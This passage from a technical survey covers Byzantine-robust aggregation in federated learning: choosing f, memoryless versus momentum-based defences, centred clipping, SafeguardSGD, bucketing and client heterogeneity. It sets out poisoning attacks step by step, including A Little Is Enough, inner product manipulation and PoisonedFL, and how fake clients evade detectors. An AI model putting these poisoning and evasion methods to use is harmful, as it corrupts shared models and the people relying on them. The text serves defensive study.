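
### Setting f when the server samples clients

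The right $f$ for a run isn't the malicious share of the population multiplied by the number of clients sampled. If a share $p$ of a large population is malicious and the server samples $n$ clients at random, the chance that more than $f$ of them are malicious is

$$P(X>f)=\sum_{k=f+1}^{n}\binom nk p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If 5% of clients are malicious and each round samples 50, a round has 2.5 malicious clients on average. An operator who doubles that and sets $f=5$ will still underestimate the number of malicious clients in about 3.8% of rounds.

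How much this matters depends on the rule. The trimmed mean fails abruptly. If the operator sets $f=1$ for the seven reports above, the trimmed mean discards one −10 and the honest 1.4, and averages the rest to −1.26. The error has no limit, because the malicious clients could have sent −10 million. They can send huge values in every round until one gets through, even if the server discards them most of the time, and a single such step can put the model in any basin. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians don't use $f$, and their errors stay bounded as long as malicious clients make up less than half of the round.

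For rules that need $f$, a sensible choice is the smallest value that the number of malicious clients is unlikely to exceed in any round of the run. If 5% of the population is malicious and the server samples 50 clients in each of 1,000 rounds, keeping that risk below 1% requires $f=11$, or 22% of the sampled clients. A trimmed mean would then discard 22 of the 50 values in each coordinate. Bulyan needs 47 clients for $f=11$, so 50 are enough, but a longer run that required $f=12$ would need 51. The 1/12 limit in Lee and colleagues' theory allows only four malicious clients out of 50, and about one round in ten has more.

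Sampling more clients helps. With 500 per round, $f=48$, which is under 10% of the sample, gives similar protection. The formula assumes the attacker can't influence the sampling. If clients volunteer or the server prefers those with fast connections, malicious clients may make up a larger share of the sample than of the population.

### Small federations and large models

In a federation of a few hospitals or companies, some rules become redundant or lose their guarantees. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) used four clients. With four values, the median and the trimmed mean with $f=1$ are both the average of the middle two, so testing both adds nothing. Krum can run, but its guarantee requires five clients. With four, it scores each report by its distance to just one neighbour, so a malicious client can copy any honest client's report. The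 two identical reports then get a score of zero, the lowest possible, and Krum updates the shared model using only that report. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) likewise notes that distance-based rules need a minimum number of honest neighbours, while most evaluations use 20 to 100 synthetic clients.

Krum's $n^2$ scaling becomes a problem with many clients, particularly if they hide their individual updates from the server. *PRoVeFL* (2026) measured the overhead of several rules under this kind of private aggregation. For a model with 100,000 parameters and 200 clients, Krum needed more than 26 GB of communication, while a simple check of each update's length needed 0.005 GB. The trimmed mean's overhead was manageable, and FLTrust needed much less communication than either Krum or the trimmed mean. Language models can have thousands of times as many parameters, so these figures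 are only a guide to which rules have high overhead.

Memory limits even RandEigen. For a billion parameters, its random matrix has about two trillion entries, although a server can generate them in pieces. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) applied RandEigen one layer at a time and still had to split large layers. Splitting weakens the guarantee because malicious clients can cause error up to the bound in each part separately. If the model has 100 parts with equal bounds, the total error can be ten times the bound for one part. A coordinate-wise rule treats each of the $d$ coordinates as a separate part, so the factor can reach $\sqrt d$.

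Recent work on language models mostly shrinks the updates before applying a robust rule. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) freezes the original model and has clients adapt it with LoRA, which trains a pair of thin matrices for each large one. For a $4096\times4096$ weight matrix, LoRA with eight columns per thin matrix trains 256 times fewer numbers, which would reduce a $\sqrt d$ factor by 16. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) fine-tunes language models with zero-order gradients, which estimate the slope from changes in the loss along chosen directions. This greatly reduces communication. Either approach makes a robust rule easier to run, but a small set of trainable numbers can still hold a harmful behaviour, so a smaller $d$ doesn't guarantee protection against targeted attacks.

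### Matching the rule to the run

Filtering has the strongest theoretical support when the model is large, each round has many clients, and few of them are attackers. If the malicious share is uncertain, a rule that doesn't depend on $f$ is safer than a trimmed mean that assumes a low $f$. Every rule in the table leaves some error that malicious clients can push in the same direction every round, so momentum and other ways of using past reports also matter.

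| Rule | Suits | Requires | Server cost per round | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | Uncertain $f$, many examples per client | $n\ge2f+1$ | About $nd$ | Small shifts in every coordinate add up |
| Trimmed mean | A reliable upper limit on $f$ | $n\ge2f+1$ | About $nd$ | Unlimited error if more than $f$ are malicious |
| Geometric median | Uncertain $f$, similar client data | $n\ge2f+1$ | About $nd$ per pass | Error can fall on one coordinate |
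| Krum | Few clients, very large batches | $n\ge2f+3$ | About $n^2d$ | Keeps one client's noise and can pass a large spike |
| Bulyan | Many clients, risk of single-coordinate spikes | $n\ge4f+3$ | About $n^2d$ with Krum | Small shifts in every coordinate add up |
| Iterative filtering (RandEigen) | Large models, many clients, few attackers | $f\le n/12$ for the proof | About $nd$, times logarithms | Loose constants, and large layers need splitting |
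| Norm clipping | A cheap first step before another rule | A sensible length limit | About $nd$ | Malicious reports within the limit count in full |
| FLTrust or Zeno | A possible malicious majority | Clean, representative server data | About $nd$, plus work on the trusted data | Only as accurate as the trusted sample |

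## Stopping small biases from adding up over many rounds

A shift too small to notice in any one round can still determine where training ends, because it accumulates in one direction while noise partly cancels out. Suppose the noise in one coordinate of the aggregate has standard deviation $\sigma$, and malicious clients add a constant shift $b$. After $T$ rounds with learning rate $\eta$, the noise has typically moved that parameter by $\eta\sigma\sqrt T$, while the shift has moved it by $\eta bT$. If $b=0.1\sigma$, the two are equal after 100 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the shift has moved the parameter ten times as far as the noise.

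This assumes that the honest gradients don't oppose the drift. Where the loss curves upwards with curvature $\mu$, they do, and they stop it at a distance of $b/\mu$ from the minimum. For $b=0.1$, that distance is 0.1 if $\mu=1$ and 10 if $\mu=0.01$. Small biases therefore do most of their harm along flat directions and on the gentle slopes next to a ridge or saddle.

### Two attacks from 2019

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, worked out how large a shift honest noise can hide. The malicious clients use their own data to estimate the mean $\bar g_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each coordinate, and they all send $\bar g_j + z\sigma_j$. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious. To make their value the median, they need two honest reports to lie beyond it. They therefore choose $z$ so that 24 of the 26 honest reports are expected to fall below it, which gives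 $z\approx1.43$. (Baruch and colleagues' own example divides by all 50 clients and gets 1.75. At that distance, two honest reports lie beyond the malicious value in only about 28% of coordinates, compared with about 60% at 1.43.)

A huge report would move the median at least as far, but a server that checks for outliers would discard it. The modest shift also gets past Krum, because when $z$ is below 1, a malicious report is typically closer to the honest reports than the honest reports are to each other. Because $\sigma_j$ is always positive, the shift has the same sign in every round.

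Baruch and colleagues found that if 20% of clients were malicious, they could cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50%. They could also plant backdoors, which make the model give a wrong answer the attacker has chosen, without reducing its accuracy. But the shift they can hide shrinks quickly as their share of clients falls. With 10 malicious clients out of 50, the calculation above gives $z\approx0.25$.

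The second attack works because a bounded error can still reverse a short gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta called it inner product manipulation in *Fall of Empires* (2019). All the malicious clients send $-\varepsilon$ times the average honest gradient. They succeed if the aggregate has a negative inner product with the true gradient, because the step then tends to raise the loss. Guerraoui and colleagues write both attacks as $\bar g + c\,a$, where $a$ is minus the vector of standard deviations in the first attack and $-\bar g$ in the second.

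The best value of $\varepsilon$ for the attacker depends on the aggregation rule. The median is vulnerable to large values on the wrong side of zero. If 12 of 25 clients are malicious and send such values, they can reverse the median's average output wherever every coordinate of the true gradient is below about $0.29\sigma$. Krum is vulnerable to small values. Suppose six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients send −0.1. Krum picks −0.1 because the three copies are close to each other and to the lowest honest values.

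Tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients agreed with this analysis. The median failed for every positive $\varepsilon$ tested, while Krum failed when $\varepsilon$ was 1 or less and withstood the attack when it was 10. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against a reversed vector, but they scaled it up to a large length, which Krum resists.

Malicious clients stalled the median by sending only zeros. With 13 honest values and 12 zeros, the median of a coordinate is zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. If the true gradient is $0.29\sigma$ and the noise is normal, the signs all agree in about 0.2% of rounds. The malicious clients can therefore create a false minimum without knowing anything about the honest gradients. However, they made up almost half of the clients in these tests.

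### Why rules without memory fail

The median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum and Bulyan all ignore which client sent which report in earlier rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that any such method can be left with an error in the loss of at least order

$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

however long it runs. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest gradient and $\mu$ the curvature of a bowl-shaped loss. The result holds even if all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

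To see why, suppose that in every round about 50 of 1,000 clients send $x-4$ and the rest send $x$, where $x$ is the current parameter. If all the clients are honest and each has a 5% chance of drawing an unusual example, the true gradient is $x-0.2$ and training should end at $0.2$. If instead the honest gradient is always $x$ and 100 malicious clients take turns sending $x-4$, training should end at $0$. A server without memory receives the same collection of numbers in both cases, so it must end at the same point, which is wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them.

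A server that records what each client sends can distinguish these two cases. If everyone is honest, almost every client will have sent $x-4$ at least once after 200 rounds. If 100 clients are malicious, the other 900 will never have sent it.

Karimireddy and colleagues say that training eventually diverges, which is a stronger claim than this theorem proves. For a fixed $\mu$, the guaranteed error is finite, and it grows without limit only as the loss becomes flatter. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* also does not claim that memoryless methods fail on every problem. An operator can also reduce the error without memory by using larger batches.

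Memory helps only if the same clients stay malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the attacker can control a different set of clients in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. The inner product experiments fit this case because they replaced a new random subset of the gradients in each round. Registering clients in advance makes it harder to switch identities, but it doesn't stop an attacker from compromising new devices.

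### Worker momentum

Worker momentum makes each honest client average its own gradients over time, so that its reports contain less noise for an attacker to hide in. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends the current parameters to all clients.
2. Each honest client computes a gradient $g_i$ and updates its running average, $m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)g_i+\beta m_i$, which starts at zero.
3. The client sends $m_i$ instead of $g_i$.
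4. The server combines the $m_i$ with a robust aggregation rule and takes a step.

If the noise in successive gradients is independent, averaging multiplies its standard deviation by $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$ once the average has settled. The table starts from noise with standard deviation 1 and a malicious shift of 1.43 standard deviations.

| β | Noise in an honest report | Shift it can hide | Rounds to register half of a change | Rounds to register 90% |
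|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.43 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 69 | 230 |

Averaging reduces the noise in honest gradients but not a constant malicious shift. If malicious clients keep sending a shift of 1.43, they end up 6 standard deviations from the honest mean with $\beta=0.9$ and 20 with $\beta=0.99$. To stay hidden, they must reduce the shift to 0.33 or 0.10, respectively. The lower noise also shrinks the region where 12 malicious clients out of 25 can reverse the median, from gradients below $0.29\sigma$ to those below $0.07\sigma$ or $0.02\sigma$.

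The last two columns show the drawback of a high $\beta$. When the true gradient changes, an honest client with $\beta=0.99$ needs 69 rounds to reflect half of the change, and until then what it sends is partly based on gradients from earlier parameter values. The learning rate must therefore be low enough that the model doesn't move far during those rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues' convergence theorem sets $1-\beta=8L\eta$, so raising $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.99 means a learning rate ten times smaller. They also analyse a variant that corrects for the outdated gradients and converges faster in theory.

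Momentum and larger batches both reduce noise, but momentum may work better against an attacker who is holding the model at a saddle. With $\beta=0.9$, the noise is smaller in each round but lasts longer, so over many rounds it moves the model about as far as before. The attacker's hidden push, however, is 4.4 times weaker. In the rough estimate of escape time given earlier, the exponent therefore falls by a factor of 19, for example from 100 to about 5. Batches 19 times larger would weaken the push by the same amount, but they would also weaken the noise that frees the model, so the exponent wouldn't change. This argument holds only if momentum's averaging period is short compared with the time the model takes to leave the saddle.

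With a fixed $\beta$, the remaining shift still adds up. On a flat stretch, malicious clients limited to 0.10 instead of 1.43 can move the model just as far in 14 times as many rounds. The theorem avoids this by moving $\beta$ closer to 1 as the planned number of rounds $T$ grows. The average squared gradient then falls to zero at the rate

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\frac fn\right)}.$$

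With 50 clients, five of them malicious, the malicious term is five times as large as the other term, so adding more honest and malicious clients in the same proportion helps little. The guarantee is also only first-order, so training can still end at a saddle point.

Client sampling is a bigger obstacle, because the analysis assumes that every client reports in every round. If the server samples a tenth of the clients each time, a client's last 19 gradients span about 190 rounds of training. If the population is so large that most phones take part only once, the server has no history to average for those phones.

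### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed an aggregation rule to go with momentum. Centred clipping limits how far each report can be from a reference point instead of limiting the report's length:

1. Start from a reference vector $v$, by default the previous round's aggregate.
2. Subtract $v$ from each report, and shorten any difference longer than $\tau$ to length $\tau$.
3. Average the differences and add the result to $v$. Repeat from step 2 if more accuracy is needed, although one pass is usually enough.

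The earlier example had five honest reports of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and two malicious reports of −10. With $v=1.0$ and $\tau=0.5$, the honest reports' differences from $v$ are small enough to avoid clipping, while each −10 report's difference is clipped to −0.5. The new aggregate is 0.87, compared with 0.33 for ordinary clipping with a limit of 1.4. If the same reports arrived every round, the aggregate would fall gradually and settle at 0.80, because the sum of the honest differences increases as $v$ falls, until it offsets the two malicious contributions.

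One pass takes about $nd$ operations. The proof covers at most 10% malicious clients and bounds the squared error by $4000\,(f/n)\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest reports. At 10%, that allows an error of $20\rho$, which is too loose to predict performance. The proof also requires $\tau$ to match the spread of honest reports, and that spread shrinks as $\beta$ rises. In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, final accuracy was similar for $\tau$ of 0.1, 10 and 1,000. A limit of 1,000 may rarely have shortened any reports, so the similar accuracy could mean that the attack didn't depend on long ones.

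Their main experiment trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and batches of 32. Five clients were malicious, except in the inner product manipulation attack, which used 11. Without momentum, the Little is Enough attack greatly reduced accuracy under every rule, including centred clipping. Momentum generally improved accuracy under all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without an attack.

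Centred clipping also helps when honest noise is lopsided. On a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the previous one, models trained with the median, geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common digits and reached about 75% accuracy, even though nobody was attacking. Models trained with centred clipping or the trimmed mean did not have this limit.

### SafeguardSGD

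SafeguardSGD, by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, excludes clients based on a history of their gradients kept on the server. For each client, the server adds up the gradients received in two time windows, one short and one long. In each window, it chooses as a reference a client whose sum lies within a threshold distance of the sums of more than half of all clients. It excludes any client whose sum is more than twice the threshold from the reference in either window. Then it averages the remaining gradients from the current round, adds a little random noise and takes a step. In the version they analyse, exclusion is permanent.

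The threshold grows with the square root of the window length, as summed honest noise does, while the sum of a constant shift grows in proportion to the length. Suppose the server excludes a client once its sum is six standard deviations of the summed honest noise from the reference. A client that shifts each report by 1.43 standard deviations of one round's noise crosses the threshold after 18 rounds, and one that shifts each by 0.1 crosses it after 3,600 if the window is that long. Malicious clients can avoid exclusion only by keeping their average shift below a limit that shrinks as the window grows.

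The long window also helps the method escape saddles. Where the loss curves downwards by $\sqrt\varepsilon$, descent needs about $1/(\eta\sqrt\varepsilon)$ rounds to leave, up to logarithmic factors, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues make the long window about that length. To hold the model there, malicious clients would have to keep pushing against its escape, and their total push over the window would exceed the threshold. The theorem's guarantee against saddles holds for a constant fraction of the rounds, but not necessarily for the last one. Unlike ByzantinePGD, SafeguardSGD needs only ordinary noisy gradients.

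Excluding saddles is expensive in theory. Up to constants, logarithms and the initial loss, the number of rounds is

$$\left(\frac{f^2}{n^2}+\frac1n\right)\frac{d}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

With 50 clients, five of them malicious, a million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 300 million rounds. If the goal is only a small gradient, the factor $d$ disappears and the figure is 300. The method may work much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that a run of ordinary length has avoided saddles.

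Karimireddy and colleagues object that the proof requires every honest gradient to lie within a fixed distance of the true one, which rules out even normally distributed noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues largely answer this in a footnote, where they say the result also holds, up to logarithmic factors, if large deviations are very rare. The second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that permanent exclusion is risky if the server makes a mistake, while readmitting everyone when a window ends makes the method sensitive to the window's length. An honest client with unusual data also has a constant shift of its own, so the server could exclude it for the same reason as an attacker.

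Storage is also a practical problem. The server keeps two vectors of length $d$ for each client, or 100 billion numbers for 50 clients and a billion parameters. With worker momentum, the clients store the history instead.

### PoisonedFL

In federated learning with many phones, neither kind of history is easy to collect, and an attacker can add fake clients. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) presents an attack for this setting called PoisonedFL. Through the fake clients, the attacker sees only the shared model, and doesn't know the honest clients' data or updates, or which defence the server uses.

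The design grew out of an observation about earlier attacks. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, Xie and colleagues counted how often each coordinate of a malicious update changed sign from one round to the next. In an attack that pulls the model towards a random target, more than 35% of the signs flipped in every round. In another, which pushes against the honest updates, about 10% flipped per round during the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The share later rose above 40%, the malicious updates largely cancelled each other out, and the model recovered.

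Cancellation can't explain why their version of Little is Enough, with $z=0.74$, left accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged under the median, because the attack's shift never changes sign. More likely, honest updates varied too little to hide a harmful one.

PoisonedFL fixes the direction in advance. The attacker draws a random sign, plus or minus, for each parameter and keeps these signs for the whole run. In every round, the fake clients do the following:

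1. They subtract a rescaled copy of their own last update from the last change in the model. The sizes of what remains show roughly how large honest updates are in each coordinate.
2. They send an update with those relative sizes and the fixed signs. Its length is a multiple $c$ of the last change in the model, and $c$ starts at 8.
3. They check whether the model's movement over the last 50 rounds matches the fixed signs more often than chance would explain. If not, the server is probably filtering them out, so they multiply $c$ by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5.

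The tests used 1,200 honest and 240 fake clients, and the server sampled a tenth of them in each round. Three of the defences tested are new to this report. FLAME groups clients by the direction of their models and removes suspicious groups. FLCert trains ten models on separate groups of clients and takes a majority vote. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time. The table gives test accuracy without and with PoisonedFL. Random guessing would score about 10% on the first two datasets and 1% on Purchase, which has 100 classes of shopper.

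| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 97.9 → 10.0 | 65.8 → 10.0 | 91.3 → 0.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 97.9 → 24.7 | 65.3 → 10.0 | 88.9 → 26.4 |
| Median | 95.3 → 13.5 | 65.5 → 10.0 | 83.3 → 29.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 97.9 → 11.3 | 65.3 → 10.0 | 91.7 → 46.1 |
| Norm clipping | 97.7 → 9.7 | 65.0 → 10.0 | 91.7 → 29.3 |
| FLTrust | 96.6 → 11.4 | 65.2 → 11.2 | 78.6 → 32.7 |
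| FLAME | 97.1 → 11.4 | 62.5 → 19.9 | 87.8 → 71.9 |
| FLCert | 96.7 → 11.9 | 62.1 → 10.0 | 81.7 → 56.4 |
| FLDetector | 95.3 → 10.0 | 65.5 → 10.0 | 83.3 → 0.6 |

Accuracy under attack was 10% to 28% on FashionMNIST and 4% to 25% on FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10, fake clients numbering only 5% of the honest ones defeated every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. FLDetector classified all the fake clients as honest because it identifies malicious updates by their inconsistency.

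PoisonedFL moves the model so far in a random direction that it stops working, which is closer to endless drift than to steering it into a poor minimum. The model ends up very far from its starting point, so an operator who tracks that distance has a chance of noticing. But shrinking the distance at the end of training doesn't repair the model. When Xie and colleagues rescaled the total change to a fixed length, the error fell but remained high because the direction was still wrong.

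They also tested two detectors designed for this attack. The first counted how often each client's signs flipped and removed the group with the fewest flips. It was accurate until the fake clients randomly flipped about 8% of their signs and gave those coordinates tiny values. Detection then fell to zero, and the model was again no better than guessing. The second looked for clients with nearly identical updates, and adding random noise to the fake updates defeated it.

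None of the eight defences used worker momentum, centred clipping or SafeguardSGD, so these results don't show that PoisonedFL would defeat those methods. A server that added up the updates themselves, as SafeguardSGD does, would hardly be affected by the tiny flipped values. But it would need enough reports from each client, and the honest clients' sums would have to stay close together. The attack is less of a threat to a federation of banks or hospitals that verify one another, because adding fake members is much harder there.

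### Momentum with newer optimisers

Recent work combines worker momentum with optimisers that control the length of each step. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0,L_1)$-Smoothness*, rescale the aggregated momentum to length 1 before every step. Their method, Byz-NSGDM, doesn't need a single limit on curvature. For twice-differentiable losses, the condition is

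$$\|\nabla^2F(\theta)\|\le L_0+L_1\|\nabla F(\theta)\|,$$

so curvature may grow where the gradient is long. This covers more losses than ordinary smoothness, but not the two-weight network used earlier. At that network's minima the gradient is zero, while the curvature $a^2+b^2$ can be as large as we like, so no value of $L_0$ is enough.

Over $K$ rounds, the smallest expected gradient norm falls toward a floor of $4\kappa\zeta$, where $\zeta$ measures how much honest clients differ and $\kappa$ measures the quality of the aggregation rule. The gap above the floor shrinks like $K^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. For 10,000 rounds, the theorem uses a $\beta$ of about 0.99.

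Fixed-length steps limit how far an attack can move the model in a given number of rounds, whatever the malicious clients send. But the step stays just as long when the true gradient is short, so near a saddle a small hidden shift can determine the direction of a full step.

Muon also controls the size of the step. It makes the singular values of each weight matrix's momentum roughly equal, so the update is about equally strong in all the matrix's directions. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* shows that worker momentum reduces the part of the malicious error that depends on noise, but not the part caused by differences between honest clients' data.

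In its tests, five of 25 clients were malicious, $\beta$ was 0.9 and the server used a version of the geometric median. Under an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 74.0% accuracy with Muon and 41.3% with the next best optimiser. Most of that gap seems to come from Muon training faster rather than resisting attacks better. When Muon and a simpler normalised method started from the same trained model, they reached 83.7% and 82.3% under one attack, and 85.0% and 82.4% under another. Muon lost 0.8 points less accuracy than the simpler method under the first attack and 1.9 points less under the second, but the 0.8-point difference could be due to chance.

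Average accuracy also did not reflect all of the damage. Under the adaptive attack, Muon's accuracy on its worst class fell from 72.4% to 25.1%. An attacker who could query the aggregation rule four times before choosing what to send reduced overall accuracy from 88.1% to 36.5%.

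## Allowing for honest clients whose data differ

Honest clients also send different gradients because their data differ. A children's hospital and a geriatric clinic would send different gradients even without sampling noise, and the difference would persist from round toround. Larger batches and worker momentum reduce only the noise, not this difference, which is called heterogeneity. Heterogeneity lets an attacker hide within the spread of honest gradients in every round, and it makes an unusual honest client look like an attacker.

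### Ten reports with two explanations

Suppose a server receives ten values for one coordinate, seven 0s and three 1s, and knows that three clients are malicious. If the malicious clients sent the 1s, the honest mean is 0. If they sent three of the 0s, the honest clients sent four 0s and three 1s, so the honest mean is 3/7, or about 0.43.

Any answer $x$ is wrong by $|x|$ if the malicious clients sent the ones and by $|x-3/7|$ if they sent three of the zeros. These errors add up to at least 3/7, so the larger is at least 3/14, or about 0.21. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the same limit applies to the average errors. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 0, which is wrong by 0.43 if the malicious clients sent zeros. The plain average is 0.3, which is wrong by 0.3 if they sent the ones. In the double well, a gradient error of 0.21 can stop training anywhere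 within about 0.22 of the crest.

Past reports don't show which explanation is right either, because both fit the whole history if the same three clients send 1 in every round. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses this argument to prove that, for any algorithm, there are honest losses for which the squared gradient at the final model is at least of order $(f/n)\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ again measures how much honest gradients differ. The bound holds no matter how many gradients the clients compute.

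### Honest minorities

Robust rules can discard honest minorities even when nobody attacks. If all ten clients above are honest, the mean is 0.3, but the median is still 0. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, just over half the clients send 1 and the rest send −1. With 21 clients, the mean is about 0.05, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return 1.

They then trained a network on MNIST with 20 honest clients who held different digits, some much rarer than others. Krum and the two medians scored 9 to 18 points below plain averaging, a level at which the model has learned only the two or three most common digits. When the clients' data were alike, the same rules lost at most about one point. Larger batches fix the earlier failure on rare digits, which came from very small batches, but they don't help here because a client that holds only sevens sends a gradient for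 sevens at any batch size.

An attacker can create an imbalance where there was none. In the mimic attack, every malicious client copies the report of one chosen honest client. The server can't filter out the copies without also filtering out the original, so the copied client's data count for too much in every round. With five malicious clients out of 25 and each honest client holding different digits, the attack cut Krum's accuracy to 37%, while plain averaging still reached 93%.

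### Measuring the differences

Theorists need a limit on how much honest clients differ, since no guarantee is possible without one. Write $F_i$ for the loss of honest client $i$ and $F$ for the average loss of the honest clients. The clients satisfy $(G,B)$-dissimilarity if, at every $\theta$,

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla F_i(\theta)-\nabla F(\theta)\|^2\;\le\; G^2+B^2\,\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2 .$$

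In words, the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean is at most a constant plus a multiple of the mean's squared length. $G$ accounts for the disagreement that remains where the clients' gradients cancel and their mean is zero, and $B$ accounts for disagreement that grows with the mean gradient.

The bounds quoted earlier with $\zeta$ are for the special case $B=0$, a condition that even simple problems violate. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from linear regression in which one client's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is always 0. The mean is $\theta/2$ and the average squared distance from it is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. The general condition still holds, with $G=0$ and $B=1$.

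### The error floor and the breakdown point

The condition shows where malicious clients can stop training. The squared error of an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule is at most $\kappa$ times the honest spread. If clients send exact gradients, this means

$$\Delta^2=\kappa\left(G^2+B^2\|\nabla F\|^2\right).$$

A false minimum requires an error at least as long as the true gradient. Setting $\|\nabla F\|^2=\Delta^2$ and solving gives the error floor,

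$$\|\nabla F\|^2=\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

Descent makes progress wherever the squared gradient norm is above this value. If $\kappa B^2\ge1$, no such value exists, and the rule is no longer guaranteed to stop malicious clients from cancelling the gradient, however large it is.

The best possible $\kappa$ is $f/(n-2f)$. With it, the requirement $\kappa B^2<1$ becomes

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

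This limit, the breakdown point, is below one half whenever $B>0$. For 50 clients and $f=5$, the floor is $0.125\,G^2$ when $B=0$, $0.25\,G^2$ when $B^2=4$ and $0.5\,G^2$ when $B^2=6$. At $B^2=8$ there is no guarantee, even though only 10% of the clients are malicious.

Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm works at or beyond the breakdown point, and that below it no algorithm can reduce the floor by more than a constant factor. An example with four clients shows why the breakdown point exists. One client has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, one has $\tfrac12\theta^2$, and two have flat losses and always send 0. One of the first two is malicious, but the server can't tell which, so the right answer is either $z$ or 0. In both cases the honest clients satisfy the condition with $G=0$ and $B^2=2$, however large $z$ is, so the malicious share of 1/4 equals the breakdown point $1/(2+B^2)$.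 Any answer is wrong by at least $z/2$ in one of the cases, and $z$ can be as large as we like.

In an experiment, aggregation failed at a similar share of malicious clients. Ten honest clients, each with images of a single digit, trained a simple classifier on MNIST while one to nine malicious clients reversed their gradients. Four aggregation rules, all strengthened with the mixing step described below, failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. This fits the theory but doesn't show that every possible rule would have failed at that share.

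Operators can't easily find $G$ and $B$ for a real run, because the condition must hold at every $\theta$ and the server doesn't know who is honest. For convex client losses, Allouah and colleagues show that $B^2=2L_{\max}/\mu-1$ is large enough, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any client's loss and $\mu$ measures how steeply the average loss rises. If $L_{\max}$ is ten times $\mu$, this gives $B^2=19$ and a guaranteed tolerance under 5%, though the true $B$ may be much smaller.

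$G$ can also be zero. A model with enough parameters may fit every honest client's data perfectly, so that all their gradients vanish at the same point. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the floor then disappears, provided $B^2$ and the malicious share are small enough. Near the end of training the honest clients' gradients agree, so an attacker can't pass off a harmful gradient as a normal difference between clients. The guarantee is still only first-order, meaning that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be a good minimum.

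### Bucketing

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, averages random groups of reports before the server applies a robust rule:

1. Shuffle the $n$ reports at random.
2. Split them into buckets of $s$ reports and average each bucket.
3. Apply the robust rule to the $n/s$ averages.

Each average combines reports from clients with different data, so the averages have a variance lower than that of the original reports by a factor of $s$. A minority of clients that the median would always have ignored now influences many of the buckets.

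Bucketing also lets one malicious report corrupt a whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can rise by a factor of $s$. A median needs most buckets to be clean, so with buckets of two, fewer than a quarter of the clients can be malicious. The proof for Krum allows up to a quarter of clients to be malicious without bucketing, but only an eighth with buckets of two.

Both effects are visible in the ten reports. Random pairing puts the three ones in three different pairs two times out of three. The averages are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the median is 0.5, close to the correct value of 0.43 if the ones are honest. But if malicious clients sent those three reports with values of 1,000 instead of 1, the median would be 500 in two rounds out of three, whereas without bucketing it would stay at 0.

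The table gives test accuracy on MNIST without and with bucketing in pairs. In both experiments, different clients held different digits. In the mimic experiment, 20% of the clients were malicious, which is more than the proof allows for Krum with pairs.

| Rule | No attack, some digits rare | Mimic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 → 98.7 | 92.7 → 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 → 93.3 | 37.3 → 53.2 |
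| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 → 95.6 | 64.3 → 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 → 97.3 | 78.9 → 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 → 98.8 | 91.5 → 92.6 |

Centred clipping hardly needed the help, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use. Later tests on a harder dataset went badly, though.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues criticised bucketing because its guarantee holds only on average over the random shuffles, so an unlucky shuffle can still ruin a round. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance:

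1. For each report, find the $n-f$ reports closest to it, including itself.
2. Replace the report with the average of that group.
3. Apply the robust rule to the $n$ mixed reports.

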